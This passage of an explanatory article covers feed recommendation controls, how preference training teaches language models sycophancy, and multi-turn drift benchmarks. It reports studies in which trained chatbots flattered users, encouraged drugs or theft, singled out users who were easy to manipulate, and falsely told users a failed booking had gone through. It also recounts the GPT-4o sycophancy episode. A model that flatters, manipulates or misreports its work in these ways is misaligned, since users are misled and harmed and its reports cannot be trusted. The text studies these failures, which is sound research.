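Facebook's version followed in October 2026 and accepts requests written in ordinary language. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, users who press "Interested" or "Not interested" may also be prompted to explain what they liked or disliked. Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, quotes a promise that recommendations will respond in real time, "adapting within the same session".

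A feed may respond quickly to a request without the change lasting. Trattner notes that Meta combines written instructions with its existing signals, so a request doesn't replace what the company has inferred from behaviour. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that Meta gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period. Similarly, Meta's transparency pages state that an older control, "Show less", lowers a post's ranking score "temporarily", and the company has since renamed that button "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Yet Meta says in *User Control*, updated in March 2026, that it wants people "to be in charge of the types of content" they see.

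TikTok has one tool for adjusting how often topics appear and another for filtering out keywords. Trattner points out that, according to TikTok, the topic tool does not eliminate subjects entirely. TikTok has long generally advised users to shape their feeds through behaviour rather than instructions. Kaplan and colleagues quote it telling users in 2020 that the best way to curate the feed was to "simply use and enjoy the app".

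Instagram also lets people reset their recommendations. The feed then starts learning again from what they do, so an unwanted interest that the reset removed can build up again.

None of these statements specifies how much later viewing it takes to bring back a topic that someone has removed. Outside researchers don't seem to have tested the new controls either, so the claims about how well they work come from the companies. Chris Cox, a senior Meta executive quoted in BetaNews' *Meta is giving all US Instagram users control over the Reels algorithm*, called Instagram's tool "quite powerful" for steering recommendations, but he was giving an opinion at a launch, which can't replace a test. Trattner calls testing corrections over time "the next step".

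Researchers could use cloned accounts to test whether an instruction to stop showing a topic expires or is overridden by later behaviour. They could make four copies of an account that watches a lot of cooking videos and, on two of them, tell the app to stop showing cooking. One of those two would then ignore any cooking videos it received, and the other would watch them all. The two accounts that gave no instruction would be split the same way. If cooking videos returned to the instructed account that ignored them, the instruction had probably expired. If they returned only to the instructed account that watched them, later behaviour had overridden the instruction. The test would have to run for weeks, with several sets of clones.

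### How an instruction loses its force

The invented ranking formula from the bread example shows why expiry and override are easy to confuse. It gave the lesson on shaping a loaf 2.15 points and the restaurant argument 3.78. Suppose the person now writes, "No more restaurant arguments."

The app could treat this as a filter and remove such videos before scoring anything. The person would then see no more arguments, however they behaved, except any the classifier missed.

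The app could instead subtract a fixed penalty, say 2 points. The argument's score falls to 1.78, and the bread lesson moves ahead of it. Then a friend sends the person a clip of a restaurant argument, and they watch it to the end. If the app now predicts forty seconds of viewing for the next argument, as it did earlier after a single long view, that clip scores 4.28 before the penalty and 2.28 after it. That is just enough to beat the bread lesson, so the app shows arguments again even though it is still applying the full penalty.

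A third possibility is that the penalty fades. If it halves every week, the argument scores 2.78 after one week and returns to the top, even if the person has watched nothing like it since.

The person would probably conclude that the app forgot what they said, whether the penalty was fixed or fading. That is roughly true only of the fading penalty. With the fixed penalty, the app still has the instruction and is applying it, so better memory would not help. The company would need a larger penalty or a filter.

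A request for more of something can fail in the same way. Suppose the person adds "bread baking" as an interest and the app gives bread videos 2 extra points for two weeks. The loaf lesson now scores 4.15 and beats the argument. A temporary boost makes some sense, because the person has little viewing history with a new topic and needs a chance to build some. But when the two weeks end, the lesson drops back behind the argument unless the person has been watching bread videos for much longer than the app expected. Requests are most likely to lapse when they are for things that people value but don't watch for very long.

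### Should the instruction or the behaviour win?

Companies have good reasons to let behaviour count against an old instruction. People change their minds and rarely go back to update their settings. Someone who blocks football after a miserable season may be watching every match again by the following autumn. If the feed still hid football, it would be following a request the user had forgotten, and the user couldn't easily notice the mistake because the videos would never appear.

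Instructions can also be badly worded or misunderstood. A person who writes "no politics" may still want to know that the council is closing their child's school. Topics overlap and classifiers make mistakes, so a strict filter can remove things the person never meant to exclude. If they keep seeking out stories about the school, that is evidence that the app is applying the instruction too broadly. YouTube's concern about echo chambers also applies, since one press can block a viewpoint permanently and the person may never come across it again.

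The strongest argument for following the instruction is that some people write one because they don't trust their own behaviour. Suppose someone trying to stop gambling tells the app to remove sports betting, then late one night watches three betting videos to the end. In the terms used by Kleinberg and colleagues, the forward-looking self gave the instruction to restrain the impulsive self, which watched the videos. If those views cancel the instruction, the control works only for people who were not tempted by the videos and hardly needed it.

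Overriding a block also does more harm than honoring one the user later regrets. A person who regrets a block can remove it if the app lists what they have blocked. But if the platform keeps overriding a block, the person has to keep repeating it, each time after seeing what they asked not to see. One of Mozilla's participants described having to "routinely" prune recommendations for this reason. In Engadget's *YouTube's 'dislike' barely works, according to new study on recommendations*, Becca Ricks, a co-author of the Mozilla study, called inferring what people want instead of asking them "a little bit of a paternalistic way to operate".

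Trattner proposes handling requests differently depending on what the user asked for. When a user asks to see less of something, the feed could keep adapting, as long as the platform says so. A request to pause or remove a topic should hold for its stated duration, and reading one related article should not end it. Removing a topic from recommendations should not stop the user from finding it through search or affect the accounts they follow. The platform should also tell users what it will show instead.

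European law supports parts of this. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms in the EU, requires them to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend feedback controls with lasting effects. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of Kaplan's co-authors, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as described is a "dark pattern", meaning a deceptive design, and violates the Act. That argument depends on what the platform says the button does, so it would be hard to use against a topic control that the platform openly says does not remove topics.

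Trattner's division is sensible, and the type of later behaviour should matter too. Watching a video the feed put on screen is weak grounds for cancelling an instruction, because the person did not look for it. Searching for the topic or following an account devoted to it is a new request, so a platform can reasonably check whether the earlier instruction still applies.

Checking would not be difficult, since Facebook already asks follow-up questions about individual posts. If someone who had blocked sports betting started watching it again, the app could ask whether they still wanted it blocked and keep the block in place until they answered. The app should probably ask the next day, when the person is less likely to be doing what the block was meant to prevent.

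## How training on approval teaches a language model to agree

When the owner of the coffee van asks a chatbot for a critical review, the request is part of the model's input, and there is no viewing history to weigh against it. If the reply still leans towards praise, the model probably learned to do this in training, and researchers most often blame preference training. People like it when others agree with them, so a model trained to write answers people like may learn to agree. Mathematical analysis shows when this would happen, but experiments published in 2026 have produced conflicting results about how much of the sycophancy in real models it explains.

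### From a rater's choice to a reward

Suppose a user writes, "I think sourdough only rises if you add packet yeast." One answer agrees, and another explains that the wild yeast in the starter is enough. Some raters will prefer the first because it sounds kinder, and others because they believe the same thing as the user.

A reward model usually turns such choices into scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

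P(raters prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If raters choose each answer half the time, the difference is zero. If 62% choose the agreeing answer, its reward must be 0.5 higher than the correct answer's to fit their choices. A reward model that assigns this difference has correctly learned what the raters prefer.

### From the reward to the trained model

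The next stage of training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but it also penalises the model for moving far from where it started. The penalty helps to stop the model from turning into a generator of strange text that happens to score well. Training tries to maximise:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number β is the optimisation pressure. When β is large, the penalty for distance is small and the reward matters most.

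With only two possible answers, the result takes a few lines to derive. Let p₀ be the probability of the agreeing answer before training and p its probability afterwards. The log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Each small increase in p gains the difference in reward between the two answers, and costs 1/β times the amount by which the log-odds have already moved. The best value of p is where the gain equals the cost:

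ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) = β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting)

The same reasoning works for any number of answers and gives a general rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the model starts with a 30% chance of agreeing about the yeast, and agreeing gets a reward 0.5 higher than correcting. At β = 1, the agreeing answer has a weight of 0.3 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.495, and the correct answer keeps its weight of 0.7. The chance of agreeing becomes 0.495/1.195, or about 41%. At β = 4, the agreeing answer's weight is 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22, and the chance of agreeing is about 76%.

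| Chance of agreeing before training | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 36% |

The raters were split 62 to 38, but under strong pressure the trained model agrees almost every time. In the lower row, a model that was nearly sure of the right answer is much harder to shift. Real training only approximates this rule, because the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and the language model can't adjust every probability freely.

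### When agreement grows and when it shrinks

A model can agree with or correct a user in thousands of wordings, each with its own reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that training makes agreement more common on a given prompt exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones, where β is how strongly training optimizes for reward. When β is small, this amounts to comparing average rewards, but as β grows, the few highest-scoring answers count for most of each average.

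For example, suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the rest are charming enough to score 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.3. If the model starts at 30% agreement, training at β = 0.5 lowers that to 26%, but training at β = 2 raises it to 71%. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

The problem comes from a bias towards answers that agree with whoever is asking. Raters might favour agreement with a user who thinks a tax is too high as much as agreement with one who thinks it is too low. Balancing the opinions in the training data doesn't remove this bias.

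To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The same reward model can therefore teach a language model to agree on some subjects and to correct people on others, so the overall effect depends on the mix of questions.

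The paper also derives a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false claim:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average e^(β × reward) of agreeing answers / average e^(β × reward) of correcting answers)

If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the yeast example, λ is 0.5 at any β, which cancels the agreeing answer's advantage and returns the chance of agreeing to 30%. In the example with the charming answer, λ is zero at β = 0.5 and about 0.86 at β = 2. The penalty produces the model closest to the one training would otherwise have created, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model did. The correction therefore interferes as little as possible with what else the model learned.

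The correction only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that was sycophantic before preference training stays that way. It also requires developers to know which users are wrong, so it can't be used for matters of judgement, such as most of the coffee van conversation. Developers must also detect agreement reliably, even when an answer only implies it. The researchers did not train a model with their penalty, although earlier experiments they cite found that subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduces sycophancy.

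### What raters have rewarded

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for a bias towards agreement in raters' choices on 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But each feature changed the probability of a rater choosing an answer by at most about six percentage points. Raters also preferred truthful answers, and this preference conflicts with the one for agreement only when the user is wrong.

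The researchers tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that confirmed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so it was probably more persuasive than anything a user would normally see.

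Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When it was used to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers adopted a user's wrong answer or repeated a user's mistake less often. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, models repeated users' mistakes more often, and their feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

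*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, weakens the claim that raters simply like agreement. It graded answers in three sets of human preference data, including the Anthropic set, and separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. The table compares the answers raters preferred with the alternatives.

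| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters tended to prefer the more agreeable answer in all three datasets, though only slightly in Community Alignment. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

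Part of the difference may come from who rated the answers. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using the site, whereas Community Alignment uses ratings from annotators recruited in five countries to study differences in values. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person believes the mistakes in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena result fits this idea, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train any models on the human data, so they measured what raters rewarded but not what a model would learn from those ratings.

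### When an AI judge applies the values

Developers can also have a language model rate answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria could teach a model to agree. They picked 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that seemed especially likely to make a rater favour sycophantic answers, and asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

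The researchers then trained 40 copies of a small Llama model, one to satisfy each value and one to satisfy its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a copy trained with a neutral judge. The gap between values and opposites grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to almost 3 points at the end.

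Few individual values had a clear effect. On a seven-level scale of agreeableness, 38 of the 40 copies had 95% confidence intervals that overlapped the neutral copy's. The pairs together are stronger evidence, because in all 20 the copy trained on a value agreed more than the copy trained on its opposite. If the values made no difference and the pairs were independent, that would happen by chance about once in a million times. But the researchers had selected these values to produce the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. Carelessly written criteria can therefore make a model more sycophantic, but the experiment can't show how often this happens in commercial training.

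Training a language model to be warm can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by about 11 points when the user also stated a belief.

### Agreement from data that contains none

DPO needs no separate reward model because it rearranges the rule derived above, so that an answer's reward depends on how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

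reward = (1/β) × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant

Training then raises this quantity for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. (Papers on DPO usually write β for what is 1/β here.)

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers publish its training data and saved versions. The researchers asked it 1,000 factual questions it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimization (DPO).

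The preference data seems an unlikely cause of the model's sycophancy because, judging by its content, it should have discouraged it. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of them. None showed a model wrongly giving in. An AI judge found slightly less agreement in the preferred answers (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred about 11% of the time.

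The explanation seems to be which models wrote the answers. In nearly half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model's answers are generally better, so this is a cheap way to create preference data without raters. But the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged.

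When one model supplies all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, training rewards anything the first is more likely to write than the second. The first model is roughly 22.5 times as likely to give in, so giving in earns a reward of about ln 22.5 ≈ 3.1, even if no example shows it. Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels so that the small model's answers, originally rejected, became the preferred ones. The trained model gave in 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time with the swapped ones. Across 15 pairs of models, the log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy.

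Six related training objectives raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Training a model only to imitate the preferred answers had less than half the effect, which suggests that the contrast with the rejected answers matters. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples didn't help, because the signal is spread thinly across the dataset. Data in which GPT-4.1 chose between answers from many models also had less than half the effect of the full dataset. The experiments covered only two families of fairly small models and one kind of test.

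No human in this experiment approved of a sycophantic answer. People's preference for agreement is therefore only one explanation of how preference training produces sycophancy, and developers who remove every flattering answer from their data may still train a sycophantic model.

### How much was there already

Yang and colleagues doubt that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on saved versions of three open models, which gave nine comparisons. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every comparison, the model had reached at least 92% of its later score by the end of supervised fine-tuning. That stage used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and it included all the datasets most closely associated with sycophancy inside the models.

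One of the three models was OLMo 3 7B, on which Blank and colleagues had found a large effect. In the comparable test, Yang and colleagues found that it abandoned correct answers 60.5% of the time before DPO and 63.8% afterwards. The odds of giving in rose by about 15%, whereas they more than tripled in Blank and colleagues' study, so the higher starting rate doesn't explain the smaller increase. The kind of pressure may explain it, since Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to cited sources, while Blank and colleagues mostly used a single blunt sentence. DPO may have made a model that already yielded to strong objections yield to mild ones too. Both groups found that another model, Tülu 3, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO.

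Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile many such conflicts. They tested 13 versions of models from five families and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. If the question includes a wrong claim, even a model trained only to predict text moves towards it, and moves further if the claim comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But if the user objects after the model has answered, these models mostly keep their answer. Every later version they tested, from supervised fine-tuning onwards, gave in more often. Preference training then increased this tendency in one family and reduced it in another.

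Their study also shows why counting changed answers can be a misleading way to measure how much a user's claim influences a model. They measured this influence and the model's certainty in log-odds, the same units as in the derivation above. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is 90% sure of its answer has log-odds of 2.2 in favor of it, and one that is 99% sure has log-odds of 4.6. A claim that lowers the log-odds by 3 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although it influences both equally. Later training made models much surer of their answers, so a claim in the question changed those answers less often, even though it influenced the models no less.

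Preference training may still be partly responsible, because language models often write the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, and those models had already been through preference training. A new model may learn to agree by imitating an older one that learned to agree from raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule this out, since the companies behind the older models don't publish the details.

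### Training on users' own reactions

Companies can train models on feedback from users as well as paid raters, and user feedback is free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored the risks in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn more positive ratings in settings such as therapy-style chats and travel booking.

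Within a few rounds, the chatbot encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal. When its booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the failure and rated an honest error message badly. In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

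The rule derived earlier helps explain this, because it shifts the answers to each prompt separately. If a few users reward agreement more than correction, the rest do the opposite, and the prompt reveals who is asking, training will teach the model to agree with the few and correct the rest. Average scores can then look normal, and the trained models scored about the same as before on standard sycophancy tests. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually can't target a paid rater like this because it knows nothing about the individual. Their users were simulated, and some of the settings were designed to reward manipulation, so the results show that this kind of training can produce such behavior but not how common it is.

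A few months later, OpenAI had this kind of problem with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong and changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

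According to OpenAI's longer account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a correcting answer 0.6 higher than an agreeing one, while thumbs ratings score the agreeing answer 1.0 higher. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the correcting answer leads by 0.28. At β = 4, a model that started at 30% agreement falls to 12%. If the same ratings make up 50% of the reward, the agreeing answer leads by 0.2 and the model rises from 30% to 49% agreement.

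OpenAI's checks before release were poorly suited to catching the problem, because none of the required evaluations measured sycophancy. People in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and the company's other evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Immediate approval had therefore helped both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

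This is the best-documented case of sycophancy spreading in a commercial chatbot, but the documentation comes from the company responsible. The company calls its diagnosis an early assessment and has published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings. The theory would predict this episode, but the published evidence doesn't isolate the cause.

OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar by giving 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, more than twice the gap that the grading criteria had produced. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were clearer than most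 real users' histories, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

### How far this resembles engagement ranking

When the coffee van's owner gives a thumbs-up, or a viewer watches a restaurant argument to the end, that reaction can reward something the person had asked to avoid. In both cases, a company may also check the result in short trials that rely on the same quick reactions. Williams and colleagues consider training chatbots on live users and on simulated ones, and point out that recommender systems already learn in both ways.

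However, a reward model takes the request as input, whereas the ranking formula in the bread example had no term for what the person had searched for. A rater who sees that the owner asked for criticism can mark down an answer full of praise. Preference training therefore makes a model follow requests more closely whenever raters judge an answer by what the user asked for, but it causes problems when they reward the more pleasant answer instead.

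A feed that ranks strictly by score will always put a video with a lead of 0.5 first. For a language model at β = 1, the same lead raised the chance of agreement only from 30% to 41%, because training penalises moving away from the starting model. However, a language model can word its agreement to suit the person asking, while a feed can only choose from videos that already exist.

The difference between feeds and chatbots that matters most for drift is when they learn. A feed can respond to each video a person watches, so its predictions may change several times in an evening. A chatbot's training is normally finished before the conversation starts, so fifteen objections from the coffee van's owner don't retrain it. They are, however, added to the text the model reads before each reply. By the end, that text contains one request for criticism and fifteen objections to the criticism given.

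## How conversations move away from the request over many turns

When a user asks a chatbot for criticism and then objects fifteen times, the chatbot may hold its position to the end, give in at the third objection and stay there, or give in and later return to its original position. One score for the whole conversation would hide these differences, so researchers score every reply.

### Counting the turns until a model gives in

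In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests called SYCON-Bench and a measure called *Turn of Flip*, the turn at which a model first abandons the position it should hold. In one test, they told a model to keep to an assigned side in a debate. The user then sent the same message four times, disagreeing without giving reasons, so nothing in the conversation justified a change of position. GPT-4o judged each of the five replies.

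The published values can be read as the average number of turns a model kept its position, up to a maximum of five. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 4.97, GPT-4o 4.67 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 0.83. A second measure, *Number of Flip*, counts how often a model changes sides from one reply to the next. The Qwen model changed sides 2.63 times on average, out of a possible four. It gave in almost at once, but then switched back and forth instead of continuing to agree with the user.

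An average Turn of Flip can mislead. A score of 2.5 could come from a model that always gives in halfway through, or from one that gives in immediately in half its conversations and never in the rest. The coffee van owner would have very different experiences with the two.

### A constant risk or a resting level

Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance of abandoning the user's request at each turn and never returns to it once it has done so. After 20 turns, about 36% of conversations (0.95²⁰) are still on the request, and the share keeps falling towards zero.

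Now suppose a chatbot that has left the request also has a 20% chance of returning to it at each turn. The share of conversations on the request then changes as follows:

next share = 0.95 × current share + 0.20 × (1 − current share)

The share stops falling when as many conversations return as leave, which happens at 80%.

| Turns | On the request, no way back | On the request, 20% chance of returning |
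|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 85% |
| 10 | 60% | 81% |
| 20 | 36% | 80% |
| 50 | 8% | 80% |

By turn 20, 64% of each chatbot's conversations have strayed from the request at least once. A test that stops at the first failure would therefore give both chatbots the same score, even though one follows the request most of the time and the other has usually stopped for good by then.

### Distance from a model that remembers the goal

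Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift usually levels off. They didn't sort replies into on and off the request. Instead, they measured how far a model's behaviour was from that of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the original goal in front of it at every turn. Both models read the same conversation, and each gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also measured distance from the starting model in preference training:

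D = sum of q × ln(q/p) over all possible next pieces

Here q is the tested model's probability for a piece and p is the reference model's. If the reference model gives a formal word 90% and a chatty word 10%, and the tested model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

To find out whether the divergence levels off, the researchers fitted a straight line to its change from one turn to the next:

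ΔD = a + bD

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. The resting level, where ΔD is zero, is −a/b. With invented values of a = 6 and b = −0.3, the resting level is 20. A divergence of 10 would rise by 3 on the next turn, and a divergence of 30 would fall by 3.

The published estimates appear to come from an eight-turn rewriting task. The model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit, while the user asked for changes that conflicted with these rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. In some runs, the researchers restated the original rules at turns 3 and 6.

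| Model | Fitted line without reminders | Resting level | Fitted line with reminders | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 − 1.43D | 20.4 | 42.9 − 2.44D | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.5 − 1.05D | 14.8 | 15.8 − 1.01D | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.7 − 0.96D | 1.8 | 0.7 − 1.25D | 0.6 |

Reminders lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but raised it slightly for the larger one. The paper nevertheless describes the downward shift as consistent.

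Divergence did not rise steadily in this task, which counts against the idea that errors always accumulate as a conversation gets longer. The fitted lines are weaker evidence that something brings a model back after it drifts. Suppose the divergence at each turn were a random number around 15, unrelated to the turn before. A high value would usually be followed by a lower one because high values are uncommon, and the fitted line would be about 15 − 1.0D. The larger Llama model's lines look almost exactly like this.

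The line used to estimate the resting level of 17.6 implies swings that keep growing. Each turn multiplies the distance from that level by 1 + b, which here is −1.44, so a conversation one unit above the level would be 1.4 units below it on the next turn and 2.1 units above it on the turn after that. The 17.6 is therefore better read as roughly the average divergence with reminders than as a level the model settles at. The estimate is also rough because each eight-turn run has only seven changes between turns.

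Much of the divergence may have been there from the start, because Llama words things differently from GPT-4.1 even when both follow the instructions, and a constant gap is not drift. Also, when the user asks for an anecdote, a model that adds one is following the user's latest request, even though the original rules were mandatory under its standing instructions.

The other experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. Dongre and colleagues tested the simulated customers, not the assistants. Three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 7B, each played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. All three are now old and small by commercial standards. Divergence again stayed within a narrow band, and reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced it by 6% to 12% on average. An AI judge also rated how well the customers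 kept to their goals and characters. With the reminders, its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

Simulated customers can stray from their goals, and reminding them of those goals helps. This matters for other tests of drift because many of them rely on simulated users. The finding is only indirect evidence about whether an assistant keeps to what a real customer asked for.

### Losing track of a request made in pieces

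People often explain what they want a bit at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) tested how this affects a model when the user isn't arguing with it. They took programming, arithmetic, summarising and other tasks that existing tests state in one message, and split each task's instructions into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

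In one task, the model must work out how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because 8 of the 20 he makes each hour melt. When the task is split across turns, the melting comes last, so a model that answers as soon as it has the first two numbers will give three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces over several turns than when the original instructions came in one message. To check that the splitting hadn't removed or garbled anything, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Performance was then about 95% as good as with the original wording, so the models could understand the pieces. They often had several attempts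 when the pieces came one at a time, and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct, but they still did badly.

The models got worse mostly by becoming less consistent. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times and compared the best runs with the worst. The best runs scored only 16% lower than with complete instructions, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled. The same request could get a good answer on one attempt and a useless one on another.

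The researchers then tried repeating the user's instructions. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model got the instructions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, each turn repeating all earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| In pieces, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

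Restating all the instructions at the end recovered only about half of the loss. If the models had merely forgotten the early ones, this should have worked almost as well as giving complete instructions from the start. The remaining loss probably comes from the models' own earlier answers, since wrong answers stay in the conversation even after a reminder. The researchers found that models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on those first answers.

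No user in this experiment disagreed with anything, so a tendency to agree can't explain the results. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards and found that the average loss in accuracy had shrunk only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

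This failure differs slightly from the one in the coffee van conversation, where the chatbot had the whole request from the start. In the split tasks, the request is incomplete until the last piece arrives, and the model fails to revise its answer to fit the full request. In both cases, the final reply doesn't match what the user has said.

### Pressure and new evidence

A chatbot that changes its answer after an objection may be giving in, or it may have learned something. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) use two rules to tell these apart. Once a model has taken a supported position, the user's insistence, distress or status should not change that position, but new facts or better reasoning should. Refusing to accept that the user is right breaks the second rule.

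Their example is a team leader who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the team leader says, "I need you to take my side," the chatbot should still say that the colleague's intent is unproven. If the team leader produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the chatbot should change its view. Similarly, a signed licence for the coffee van would be evidence, but saying for the fifth time that repairs won't be a problem would not.

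Some cases in between are harder to judge. The owner might say that the van is under warranty for three years, without a document to prove it. A sensible reviewer would reply that a warranty would cover much of the repair risk if it exists and covers the right parts. A measure that counted every softer reply as a failure would penalise this reasonable, conditional concession.

### How long current models hold out

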